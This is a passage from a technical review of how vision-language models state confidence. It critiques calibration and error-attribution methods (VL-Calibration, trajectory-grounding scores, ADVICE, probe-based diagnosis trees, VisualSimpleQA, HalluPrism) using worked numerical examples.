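*PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) also separates seeing from reasoning during training, but it uses the known answer to judge each step. It splits each rollout into sentences and measures how much each one changes the model's log-probability of the right answer. If a correct reading of the clock raises the probability of "12:40" from 10% to 40%, the gain is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If a misreading lowers it from 10% to 2%, the gain is −1.61. A decisive misreading therefore lowers the step's score, which VL-Calibration's pseudo-label cannot ensure.

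*PDCR*, presented at CVPR 2026, finds the visual steps by comparing each sentence's probability given the real image with its probability given a white one. It then chooses the cut-off that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible. When assigning reward, it compares visual steps only with other visual steps and textual steps only with other textual steps, because the textual steps, about 69% of the total, would otherwise largely set the scale for both. The split agreed with GPT-5's labels for 76.2% of steps, which is modest given that calling every step textual would agree for about 69%. Some steps also belong to both kinds. For example, one step counted as textual combines earlier observations to conclude that a clock shows 5:30.

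On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 51.5% with GRPO, 52.2% with step rewards but no split, 52.3% with a random split and 52.9% with the full method. On the 3B model, the full method scored 0.8 points higher than step rewards without a split and 1.1 points higher than a random split. The correct split seems to help, but differences this small could partly reflect variation between training runs.

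Yoon and colleagues trained for accuracy and did not ask the model to state its confidence. Their step gains could supply a target for visual confidence that depends on the right answer, but the target would be imperfect because the reward for each step also includes a discounted share of the gains from later steps. A correct reading of the clock would lose some credit if the model then subtracted wrongly.

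## Does the score depend on what the model wrote? The trajectory-grounding tests

In the hand-labelled test of VL-Calibration, average visual confidence was 43 points higher when the model read the image correctly than when it misread it. But the two groups contained different images, some harder to read than others. A model that stated 40% for every small or blurred clock face would also show a gap, even if its confidence did not depend on the time it wrote down.

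Yang and colleagues changed or hid parts of a model's reply and measured whether its stated confidence changed. They call the image description, reasoning and answer together the trajectory. They tested the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, before and after VL-Calibration training, and concluded that the models' confidence was largely independent of the trajectory. Some of their tests support this conclusion much better than others.

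### Swapping parts of a reply

For each reply, another VLM wrote five alternative descriptions and five alternative lines of reasoning. Yang and colleagues replaced the original description or reasoning with one alternative at a time, left the rest of the reply unchanged, and recorded the probability the model gave to each confidence score from 0 to 10. They also swapped in other candidate answers.

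Yang and colleagues compared the resulting distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. They counted anything up to 0.1 as nearly unchanged. For example, if a model is split evenly between 8 and 9 with one description, and gives 80% to 8 and 20% to 9 with another, the divergence is 0.07, which counts as nearly unchanged.

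The table shows how often confidence stayed nearly unchanged in the 4B models. The ranges cover four sets of mathematics problems with images.

| Part swapped | Before VL-Calibration | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The increase for descriptions was much smaller in the 8B models, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

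The description figures are weaker evidence than they look. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt asked for a description that differed from the original but was still consistent with the image. Two correct descriptions of the same clock should get the same visual confidence, so a model is right to leave its score unchanged when one replaces the other. VL-Calibration may simply have made the model less sensitive to wording.

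The measure also differs between the two models, because the untrained model states one score and VL-Calibration states two. Yang and colleagues averaged the divergences of the two scores. If a new description shifted visual confidence by 0.18 and did not change reasoning confidence, the average of 0.09 would count as nearly unchanged. This averaging may explain part of the increase. For other methods, including RLCR and ConfTuner, which state one score, Yang and colleagues say calibration training weakens the independence.

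The answer figures are harder to dismiss, because confidence in the answer should change when a reply derives 12:40 and then gives 10:50. In the untrained 4B model it usually did not. This is partly excusable under VL-Calibration's design, because neither of its scores covers the answer itself. A model that reads the clock and subtracts correctly but writes the wrong time in the answer field could justifiably give both steps high scores. The harmonic mean of those scores, which is meant to be the confidence in the answer, would then be high too.

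### Hiding the reasoning

In another test, Yang and colleagues had the model write a full reply, then blocked its access to a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its description and reasoning while it stated its confidence. The model could still see the image, the question and the answer. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more of the text, but rose again when they hid all of it.

Yang and colleagues expected that confidence would fall steadily as more of the reasoning was hidden, if the model evaluates that reasoning. A rise when all of it is hidden is still not very surprising. Text with three quarters of its words missing at random looks damaged, which is a reason for doubt, whereas a model that sees none of the reasoning has an ordinary question and a proposed answer to judge.

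They turned this test into a score called TGS-self (TGS stands for Trajectory-Grounding Score). It is the average confidence with the model's own text visible minus the average with all of it hidden:

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(\text{text visible}) - \mu(\text{text hidden})\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the model's confidence distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. For VL-Calibration, the test uses the harmonic mean of the two scores. Yang and colleagues interpret a positive TGS-self as grounding and a negative one as "anti-grounding". Averaged over ten benchmarks, VL-Calibration lowered TGS-self from 0.043 to −0.012 on the 4B model and from 0.079 to −0.018 on the 8B model. The 95% interval for the 4B model runs from −0.037 to 0.013, so its true value may be zero. The 8B model's interval, from −0.029 to −0.005, lies just below zero.

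However, TGS-self can be zero even when a model's confidence depends heavily on its reasoning, a problem the paper does not raise. Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time. With the reasoning hidden, it states 60% for all of them. With the reasoning visible, it states 90% for the half with sounder reasoning and 30% for the rest. The average is 60% in both conditions, so TGS-self is zero.

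This holds for any model that is calibrated in both conditions, because the answers are the same and its average confidence must equal the same accuracy each time. A positive TGS-self therefore means that at least one of the two averages is wrong. The untrained models were badly overconfident, and seeing their own reasoning made them more so. Better calibration would produce the fall towards zero whether or not the model uses its reasoning. A more informative test would hide the reasoning and measure how much confidence changes on each reply, or how far AUROC falls.

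### Confidence around "wait"

VLMs often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" while reasoning. At least one such phrase appeared in 22.5% of the untrained 4B model's replies and in 57.2% of VL-Calibration's. Yang and colleagues cut the reasoning just before each phrase and again at the next sentence boundary, attached the model's original final answer to both versions, and compared the confidence for the two. In one reply, the untrained model wrote six of these phrases, reached a wrong answer and stated its confidence as 9 out of 10.

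Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases before VL-Calibration training and 49.0% after it, and it did not fall systematically in either model. By this measure, the trained model was more responsive, although the comparison uses its reasoning score and the untrained model's overall score.

Confidence should not always fall when a model revises its reasoning. Suppose a model misreads the Tokyo clock as 2:20, writes "wait, I mixed up the hands, it's 4:10", and finally answers 12:40. Its confidence in 12:40 should rise after the revision, because the first reading contradicts that answer and the second supports it. Confidence should fall when the model abandons a correct reading, so averaging the two kinds of case could hide both effects.

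### Inserting a known error

The second score, TGS-pair, comes closest to measuring whether a model notices a mistake in the text. It uses TGS-Bench, which has about 18,300 questions from the same ten benchmarks. Given the right answer to each question, Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote a description and reasoning that led to it. Yang and colleagues then made three flawed versions, each with one error. A smaller VLM changed a visual detail in one version and a reasoning step in another, and a program changed the answer in the third. For the clock question, a flawed description might put the short hand just past the 5 and leave everything else unchanged, including the reasoning and the answer of 12:40.

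The score for each part is the confidence with the good version minus the confidence with the flawed one, and TGS-pair is the average of the three scores. For VL-Calibration, the confidence is the visual score for descriptions, the reasoning score for reasoning, and the harmonic mean for answers. Yang and colleagues also ran tests on MM-Vet questions, which cover a mix of visual skills, and GQA questions, which ask about everyday photographs.

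| TGS-pair | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten benchmarks | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |
| MM-Vet | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| GQA | 0.107 | 0.050 | 0.145 | 0.011 |

A value of 0.065 means that confidence was on average 6.5 points higher with the good text. VL-Calibration cut the 8B model's ECE from 0.402 to 0.081 over the ten benchmarks, but the model's confidence also became slightly less responsive to errors. The 4B model's average TGS-pair fell slightly, with increases on three benchmarks and decreases on seven. Descriptions had the lowest scores of the three parts. InternVL3.5-8B had a similarly low TGS-pair of 0.069 without calibration training, and every average stayed below 0.1 when smaller VLMs rewrote the good versions.

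Some of these differences can reasonably be small. A single overall confidence estimates whether the answer is right, so it need not fall much when the error is in the description or reasoning and the answer is still correct. The model also still has the image as input, and may rightly rely on the clock shown there over a false sentence about it.

These excuses apply less to VL-Calibration's visual score, which is meant to rate the description. The model is given the image, so it has the information it needs to detect a false description. The training helps explain the weak response, because the pseudo-label averages over the whole description and measures reliance on the image and decisiveness, not truth. The flawed descriptions differ from the good ones in a median of 1.6% of their words, so a single false detail would barely change that average.

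Some of the errors may also be hard to detect. InternVL3.5-8B, acting as a judge, compared 400 pairs of each kind and identified the flawed version in 72% to 76% of them. A judge that detected half the errors and chose at random on the rest would score 75%. The judge is a fairly small model, so this doesn't show that half the errors are undetectable, but a perfect score was unlikely.

Another objection is that the model did not write the text it has to rate. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) replaced the model's wrong answer with either the correct answer or another plausible wrong one. Both replacements lowered confidence by similar amounts, so confidence seemed to depend on whether the answer was the model's own rather than whether it was correct. TGS-pair partly avoids this problem because other models wrote both versions. Presenting text as the model's own reply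 also raises its confidence in that text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when a user supplied them, but up to 60% when the same kind of answer appeared as their own.

The strongest evidence again comes from changing the answer, since a wrong answer below a correct derivation should lower confidence sharply. TGS-pair averages three parts, so if neither of the other two is negative, the answer part is at most three times the average. In that case, changing the answer lowers the untrained 8B model's confidence by at most 25 points. This model states one overall confidence, so the limited drop can't be explained, as it could be for VL-Calibration, by the lack of a score that covers the answer.

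### Telling hard images from bad readings

Low TGS-pair scores for descriptions are compatible with the large gap in the hand-labelled test. Suppose a model is given 1,000 images, 700 easy and 300 hard. It reads 95% of the easy images and 30% of the hard ones correctly, and it always states 95% confidence for an easy image and 30% for a hard one.

| | Easy images, stated 95% | Hard images, stated 30% | Mean visual confidence |
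|---|---|---|---|
| Read correctly | 665 | 90 | 87% |
| Misread | 35 | 210 | 39% |

The gap is 48 points, slightly more than VL-Calibration's 43, and the model is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence depends only on the image, so replacing a correct description with a false one would not change the score.

The hand-labelled test compares readings of different images, while TGS-pair compares two descriptions of the same image. VL-Calibration's results on both fit the idea that visual confidence mostly reflects how hard an image is, but they do not prove it, because the model might respond better to its own errors than to inserted ones. A direct test would sample many replies to the same image and check whether misreadings get lower visual confidence than correct readings.

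Models can learn a lot about their own accuracy without seeing an answer. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten text models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. On topics outside the training set, these predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the probability that the model gave to the right option, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that untrained models stated. Part of that difference may exist because Yax and colleagues measured the two differently, reading the trained predictions from a probe on the models' activations.

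The predictions matched the model's accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions they more closely matched its consistency, meaning how strongly it favoured one option, right or wrong. After training on medical questions, one model's predictions on unfamiliar medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too confident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. If visual confidence works the same way, a model that always mixes up the hands of a clock would give its wrong readings high confidence.

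*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found a similar weakness in VLMs that answer questions about medical images. It tested eight ways of estimating uncertainty on twelve models. When the researchers hid the correct option, accuracy collapsed, but the uncertainty estimates barely changed. The difficulty of the images and questions had not changed, so an estimate based on it would miss the drop in accuracy.

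A model can improve its score on ordinary calibration measures by recognising which inputs are difficult, and for many uses that is enough. But if its visual confidence depends only on the image, users cannot rely on it to judge whether a particular description of that image contains a mistake.

### ADVICE: training confidence to depend on the answer

Yang and colleagues adapted their swap test from work on text models. In *ADVICE*, presented at ACL 2026, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) collected up to 30 different answers to each question and measured the confidence that Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B stated for each. The confidence distributions were often almost the same for different answers. Seo and colleagues call this answer-independence and consider it a primary cause of overconfidence.

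Their remedy trains the model on pairs of answers to the same trivia question, one right and one wrong. If $\mu_r$ and $\mu_w$ are the mean confidences in the right and wrong answers, and JSD is the divergence between the two confidence distributions, the loss is

$$\max(0,\,0.6-\text{JSD}) + \max\big(0,\,1-(\mu_r-\mu_w)\big) + \lvert 1-(\mu_r+\mu_w)\rvert$$

A further term keeps the model producing the right answers. The JSD term pushes the two distributions apart, but it would be just as low if the wrong answer had the higher confidence. The middle term therefore pushes confidence in the right answer above confidence in the wrong one, and the last term pushes their sum toward 100%. With 90% for the right answer and 80% for the wrong one, the middle term is 0.9 and the last is 0.7.

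This is not a proper scoring rule. The loss is lowest when the model states 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one, and a model that cannot tell them apart minimizes it by stating 50% for both. That is correct for the training pairs, where half the answers are right, but too low for questions the model usually gets right. An ablation on Llama fits this. Adding the last term to the JSD term raised ECE from 0.062 to 0.195 on TriviaQA, where accuracy was about 77%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, the model had been more overconfident, and adding the term lowered ECE from 0.205 to 0.055.

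Seo and colleagues compared the full method with ConfTuner. The table shows results on MMLU, which was not in the training data.

| Model | ECE, untrained | ECE, ConfTuner | ECE, ADVICE | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, ConfTuner | AUROC, ADVICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.269 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.353 | 0.360 | 0.287 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.210 | 0.110 | 0.056 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

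ADVICE had the lower ECE on all three models and left their accuracy almost unchanged. But ConfTuner ranked answers better on Mistral and Gemma, the two models that Seo and colleagues trained with both methods on their own dataset, and it also did so on their two other test sets. ConfTuner does not compare answers to the same question, so making confidence depend more on the answer is evidently not the only way to improve ranking.

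Answer-independence alone also does not explain overconfidence, because a model that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated even though its confidence does not depend on its answers.

The training achieved its immediate aim. When Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with blank padding, the untrained models still stated high confidence, while the trained ones stated much less. Yang and colleagues propose no training method, but pairs like those in TGS-Bench could be used in the same way, to train visual confidence to be higher for a true description than for a false one.

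### Where the model computes its confidence

Seo and colleagues also found that models attended little to the answer while stating their confidence. This is weaker evidence than the swap test, because a model may assess its answer before it starts to state its confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced this process in Gemma 3 27B by blocking attention between chosen positions in the text.

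When the position that produces the confidence could not attend to the question and answer, about 10% of the stated values changed, no more than in a control test. When it could not attend to the line break just after the answer, about 21% changed. When the line break could not attend to the answer, about 20% changed, and this effect occurred in earlier layers of the network. The model apparently assesses its answer right after writing it, stores the result at the line break, and retrieves it when asked for a confidence.

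The stored assessment is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while several measures of token probability together explained 10%. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, information about confidence was also spread across the written reasoning.

This complicates the test in which Yang and colleagues hid the reasoning. They say the block applies to every token after the reasoning, which should include the answer, but they also describe the blocked tokens as the ones that generate the confidence. If the answer tokens could still access the reasoning, they might already have stored an assessment of it, and hiding the text afterwards would change little. The swap tests avoid this problem because the model processes the new text from the start.

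A model's activations often contain more information about correctness than its stated confidence does. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that a probe on Gemma 3 4B's activations had an AUROC of 0.84 on trivia questions, compared with 0.55 for stated confidence. Training the model to state its success rate over ten samples raised the AUROC of its stated confidence to 0.77, while training on shuffled targets left it at chance. But the trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points. An analysis in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* similarly suggests that calibration training mainly changes how a late stage of the network turns an existing signal into a number.

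The score may therefore depend only weakly on the text partly because the model fails to report what it has already computed, and training could correct that failure. However, these results concern short answers, and one wrong detail in a long image description may leave a much weaker trace.

### Measurement or testimony

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, argues that calibration is the wrong standard for confidence a VLM states in words. Calibration suits measurements, such as the probabilities a network computes. "I'm 95% sure" is closer to testimony, and people judge witnesses partly by the reasons they give and how they react to new evidence.

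The paper proposes three standards. Confidence should fall when something undermines the evidence, such as an object blocking the view. Confidence should also fit the reasons the model gives, and what the model says should agree with what the image shows. TGS-pair comes close to testing the second standard, because it changes the stated reasons and measures whether the confidence changes too.

As an illustration, the paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification questions, adding noise, covering parts of the image, or challenging the answer in text with or without a reason. The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but its confidence stayed near the maximum when the image was only mildly damaged, even as the evidence it cited became weaker. In text dialogues, *Not One Belief* found that changes in stated confidence came mostly from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and followed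 the number of turns instead of the evidence.

The Claude test is small, and the paper acknowledges that ordinary calibration measures also detect the overconfidence it found. The test therefore doesn't show that these measures can miss a model whose confidence doesn't depend on what it wrote. The imaginary model that states 95% for every easy image and 30% for every hard one is a better example. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence stays the same when its description of the image is false.

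*The Polite Liar* (2025) makes a related criticism, that calibration metrics evaluate probability distributions rather than what a model tells its user. This applies most directly to hidden token probabilities. When a model states its confidence, the user sees the number, so it is still reasonable to require calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time should not state 95% confidence, however well its reasons fit. Calibration and sensitivity to evidence are separate requirements, and a score meant to locate an error needs both.

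## Failing to see or failing to know: tests that attribute errors

*VL-Calibration* has no score for missing knowledge. If a VLM reads the Tokyo clock correctly but uses the wrong time difference, neither its visual score nor its reasoning score indicates that the user should look up the time zones. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) developed tests that cover this gap. They ask the model extra questions about the same image, rather than how confident it is, and use the answers to work out whether it failed to recognise what the image shows or failed to supply a fact about it.

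### One question through the tree

A photograph shows a pale tussock moth, a species native to Europe and Asia. A VLM is asked where the insect is native to and answers the East Coast of North America.

Vo and colleagues first test recognition by asking the model whether the insect is a pale tussock moth, and then whether it is each of three other insects picked at random. The model passes only if it accepts the true name and rejects the other three. A model guessing yes or no at random would pass one time in sixteen. If the model fails, they record the outcome as an unknown entity. One model failed this way on a photograph of Mukden Palace in Shenyang, which it mistook for the Forbidden City in Beijing.

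A model may also fail to recognise something because the image is poor. The photographs in the data are clear, so the researchers took some that the model recognised and degraded them with blur, noise, compression and reduced resolution together, in up to four steps of increasing strength. They used the first version that the model no longer recognised as an example of visual-evidence failure.

If the model recognises the moth but still answers wrongly, the last test puts the entity's name in the question, as in "What area is the pale tussock moth native to?", and keeps the image in the prompt.

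| Outcome | Recognises the entity | Answers the original question | Answers when told the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-evidence failure | Only before the damage | – | – |
| Unknown entity | No | – | – |
| Success | Yes | Yes | – |
| Unrecallable fact | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unknown fact | Yes | No | No |

An unrecallable fact is one the model can produce from a name but not from a picture. Vo and colleagues cite two studies of how VLMs work internally, which found that the model often recognizes what is pictured too late in the network to retrieve the fact. Giving the name in the question avoids this delay.

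The recognition test may be too easy to separate failures of recognition from failures of recall. The three wrong names come from the same broad group, such as insects, so a model that sees only a pale, furry moth could accept the right name and reject a beetle, an ant and a grasshopper. It would then fail the original question but succeed once it had the name. The tests would count this as a failure to recall the fact, when the model had actually failed to identify the species. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the test with too coarse an idea of the entity.

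The tests also have no outcome for faulty reasoning. A model that read 4:10 on the Tokyo clock and added the time difference instead of subtracting it would make the same mistake if the question gave the time in words, so the tests would record the error as an unknown fact. This matters little for the moth question, which needs one fact, but would matter a lot for mathematics problems with diagrams.

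### What went wrong most often

Vo and colleagues took questions from PopVQA, which covers celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and from the iNaturalist part of Encyclopedic VQA, which covers plants and animals. They removed yes-or-no questions, questions that offered alternatives, and any question that at least one of their models could answer from a blank white image. This left 4,863 image-question pairs from PopVQA and 2,116 from iNaturalist.

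They tested Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives the range across the four models and leaves out the artificially damaged images.

| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Success | up to 34.9% | up to 20.8% |
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |

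The most common problem was usually that the model recognised something but lacked a fact about it. Neither a better photograph nor a visual confidence score would help with these questions.

Some of these facts may be labelled "unknown" because of grading errors. A small text model, Llama-3-8B, graded any answer that did not exactly match the reference. One question is what a horse lubber grasshopper uses against predators besides chemicals, and the reference answer is "visual and auditory elements". If the model graded strictly, it could have rejected a correct answer that mentioned bright colours and hissing.

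The labels are also specific to each model. The same photograph can be labelled an unknown entity for Llama and a success for Gemma, so Vo and colleagues ran every test separately for each model.

### Predicting the failure before the answer

The tests require the entity's true name and the right answer, so nobody can run them on a new question. Vo and colleagues therefore trained probes, one for each decision in the tree, to predict the outcomes from the VLM's internal activations after it has processed the image and question but before it writes anything. Some probes use the activations at the last image token, and others use those at the last eight tokens of the prompt.

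They scored the probes by PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Like AUROC, it measures ranking and has a maximum of 1, but its chance level is the share of positive cases rather than 0.5. They compared the probes with classifiers trained on the generated answer and its token probabilities, and with ten standard uncertainty measures that need no training. For the last column, they picked the best of the ten for each model after seeing the results.

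| Decision | Chance, as reported | Best probe before the answer | Best classifier after the answer | Best uncertainty measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised or not | 0.745 | 0.867 (image token) | 0.773 | 0.777 |
| Unknown entity or damaged image | 0.314 | 0.970 (image token) | 0.591 | 0.340 |
| Right or wrong, once recognised | 0.296 | 0.627 (last eight tokens) | 0.562 | 0.314 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | 0.498 | 0.535 (last eight tokens) | 0.517 | 0.524 |

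The image token is the best place to look for recognition failures, and the end of the prompt is better for predicting whether the answer will be right. Once the model had recognised the entity, the standard uncertainty measures hardly beat chance at predicting whether its answer was correct.

The 0.970 result is less impressive than it looks because every visual-evidence failure in the data has added blur and noise, while every unknown entity is shown in a clear photograph. A probe can separate the two by detecting noise, without any information about whether the damage prevented recognition. Vo and colleagues call this part a controlled stress test and do not claim that it covers natural problems such as odd angles or obstructed views.

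They conclude that the signal separating the two factual failures is weak, but their chance levels for the second and fourth decisions look swapped. They balanced the damaged images against the unknown entities, so chance for the decision between those two should be about 0.5, not 0.314. The factual failures are not balanced, since unrecallable facts make up at most about 36% of them for any model and dataset. One of the weaker probes scored 0.332 on the factual decision, which is far below chance if chance is 0.498 but just above it if chance is 0.314. The uncertainty measures in those two rows were probably swapped too. If so, the best factual probe beats chance by 0.22 instead of 0.04, which would be a moderate signal but still too unreliable to settle individual cases.

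Multiplying the probes' probabilities along the tree gives a probability for each outcome. Suppose the probes give the moth photograph an 80% chance of recognition, a 30% chance of a right answer after recognition, and a 30% chance that a wrong answer after recognition comes from an unrecallable fact. The probability of success is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. An unrecallable fact has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 17%, and an unknown fact has 39%. The remaining 20% covers the two recognition failures. The overall confidence follows from the parts by the rules of probability, unlike VL-Calibration's harmonic mean. However, PR-AUC measures only ranking, so the results do not show whether these probabilities are calibrated.

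Combining separate probes in a tree worked better than training one classifier to choose among all five outcomes. The average PR-AUC over the outcomes was 0.492 for the tree and 0.412 for the single classifier.

### How much the repairs give away

Vo and colleagues then used the predictions to choose a repair for each question. OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out the repair, and the original VLM answered again.

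| Predicted outcome | Repair |
|---|---|
| Visual-evidence failure | GPT-5 generates a clearer version of the image |
| Unknown entity | GPT-5 names the entity and describes it in one or two sentences |
| Unrecallable fact | The VLM names the entity, and GPT-5 puts that name into the question |
| Unknown fact | The VLM names the entity, and GPT-5 supplies one to three facts relevant to the question |

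Accuracy rose by between 31 and 39 percentage points. On PopVQA it went from 22–32% to 55–64%, and on iNaturalist from 5–12% to 40–47%.

Much of this gain probably comes from GPT-5's knowledge rather than from the diagnosis. The unknown-fact repair gives GPT-5 the question and asks for facts that help answer it. For the moth, the obvious fact is that the species lives in Europe and Asia, which is the answer. This repair contributed the largest share of the gain in most of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The description of an unknown entity can also reveal the answer. An image generator that recognises a blurred palace can draw details that the blurred photograph no longer contains.

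The experiment has no comparison that would separate the two effects, such as giving every question the same help or assigning the repairs at random. If supplying a name and three facts for every question raised accuracy just as much, the routing would save effort but not improve the answers. The unrecallable-fact repair is the fairest of the four, because the name comes from the VLM and GPT-5 is instructed not to add facts.

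Even with all this help, the models got between 36% and 60% of the questions wrong. One likely reason is that both factual repairs depend on the VLM's own name for the entity. A model can accept "pale tussock moth" in a yes-or-no question but give a different name when asked to identify the moth. GPT-5 would then supply facts about the wrong species.

### The same question with and without the image

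A simpler way to separate seeing from knowing is to ask every question twice. *VisualSimpleQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 factual questions about images, written by annotators, each with a text version that states what the model would have to recognise. One image shows two ornate chairs, and the question is which city their style originated in. The text version names the style as Rococo. The answer to both is Paris.

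Accuracy on the text questions measures knowledge. The loss from adding the visual step, which the benchmark calls relative degradation, is

$$\text{RD} = \frac{\text{accuracy on text} - \text{accuracy on images}}{\text{accuracy on text}}$$

The models below are from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would presumably score higher.

| Model | Text questions | Image questions | Relative degradation |
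|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 67.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.4% | 51.2% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 62.0% | 37.0% | 40.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 50.0% | 40.8% | 18.4% |

The two Qwen models recall about equally many of the facts, but the older one's accuracy drops twice as much when it must identify the subject from a picture. The pairing makes it possible to tell whether the newer model improved in vision or in knowledge, which accuracy on the image questions alone would not show.

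Refusals distort the measure because they count as wrong answers. Llama declined to answer 26.0% of the text questions but only 13.8% of the image questions. Among the questions it answered, its accuracy fell from 67.6% on text to 47.3% on images, a relative loss of 30% instead of the 18% measured over all questions. QVQ-72B-Preview refused so many text questions that it scored higher with images, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

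Relative degradation also combines two outcomes that Vo and colleagues separate. A model may pass the text question but fail the image question because it cannot identify the Rococo style, or because it identifies the style but cannot recall Paris from the picture. The measure is also a difference between two averages, so it describes a model rather than an individual answer. The pairs could still be used to label individual questions. Failing both forms of a question suggests missing knowledge, while failing only the image form suggests a problem with recognition or recall.

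### HalluPrism: diagnosis by disturbing the input

Both methods need someone to write down what the image shows. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) avoids this by altering the input and recording how the answer and its token-based confidence change. It computes three scores between 0 and 1.

Suppose a traffic cone stands to the right of a car, and the model says with 90% confidence that it stands to the left. The visual score $V$ comes from four damaged copies of the image (blurred, cropped, darkened and noisy). If $F$ is the share of copies that change the answer and $\Delta$ is the average change in confidence, then

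$$V = 0.6\,F + 0.4\min(2\Delta,\,1)$$

If one copy in four changes the answer and confidence shifts by 0.10 on average, $V$ is 0.23. The image-removal score $L$ is the confidence with a blank image divided by the confidence with the real one, capped at 1. A model whose confidence drops from 90% to 81% without the image gets 0.90. The alignment score $A$ rises when the model changes its answer after a prompt to check the image again, or when it also answers yes to the opposite question, whether the cone is to the right.

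Prakash and colleagues proved that a single confidence score can identify the type of failure without error only if each confidence value always goes with the same type. They tested their three scores using about 58,000 answers from four VLMs on four benchmarks. A classifier that predicted the type of failure, or no failure, had an AUROC of 0.78 with confidence alone and 0.95 with the three scores.

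Most of that improvement may come from the classifier recognising the benchmark. Failure types follow the benchmarks closely, with every error on POPE counted as an object error and every error on VSR as a spatial one. VSR's alignment scores also stand out because only VSR has the opposite-question check. Adding the three scores to a classifier that already had the benchmark, the model and the confidence raised AUROC by only 0.005, but it raised Macro-F1, which gives rare types equal weight, by 0.078.

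Results within a single benchmark are more informative. On HallusionBench, which includes several types of error, AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.769. It rose by 0.016 on POPE and 0.002 on VSR, where all errors have the same label, so the classifier only had to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The scores do not correspond to separate causes either. Prakash and colleagues damaged the image, the language or the alignment between them more severely, and checked whether the matching score moved most. It did in 18 of 48 cases, compared with 16 expected by chance. The matching score moved most in 11 of 16 cases of image damage, but in only 2 of 16 cases of language damage. They acknowledge this and interpret the three scores together instead of treating each as a cause.

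People found the causes hard to identify too. Three annotators labelled 200 examples with causes such as weak visual evidence, reliance on language and misalignment. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. This disagreement would carry over to any method trained on such labels.

Using the three scores to choose a repair did not raise overall accuracy, which was 76.6% with no repair, 75.7% when every question got the same reasoning prompt, and 75.9% with matched repairs. Matching did prevent some losses. With Qwen3-VL on VSR, the reasoning prompt reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 76.2%, while matched repairs kept it at 87.6%. These repairs sharpen the image or change the instructions, but add no outside facts. Their failure to raise overall accuracy fits the suspicion that GPT-5's facts produced much of the gains of 31 to 39 points, although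 the models with those gains also started from far lower accuracy and had more room to improve.

HalluPrism has no score for knowledge. A model that recognises the moth in every damaged copy but always gives the same wrong continent would have a low visual score and pass the repeat check, so nothing would indicate that the problem is a missing fact.

### No stated score for knowledge

The probes and tests diagnose a model's errors from outside. No published method appears to train a VLM to state a separate confidence in its knowledge. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues described current methods as producing either one overall confidence score or separate scores for vision and reasoning.

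Work on "knowledge boundaries" is less relevant to attributing errors than its name suggests. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, prompted three open VLMs to say whether they were certain of their answers, and compared this with whether the answers were right. This measures overall confidence and doesn't separate errors of seeing from errors of knowing. On Visual7W, which tests basic visual understanding, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was certain but wrong on 32.6% of questions. Many of those errors were presumably misreadings of the image, not gaps in knowledge.

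They also compared each VLM with the text-only model it was built from, using matching image and text questions. The VLMs were less accurate but also less confident, so their confidence matched their accuracy better than the text-only models' did. Adding an image can therefore change overall confidence even when the question requires the same fact.

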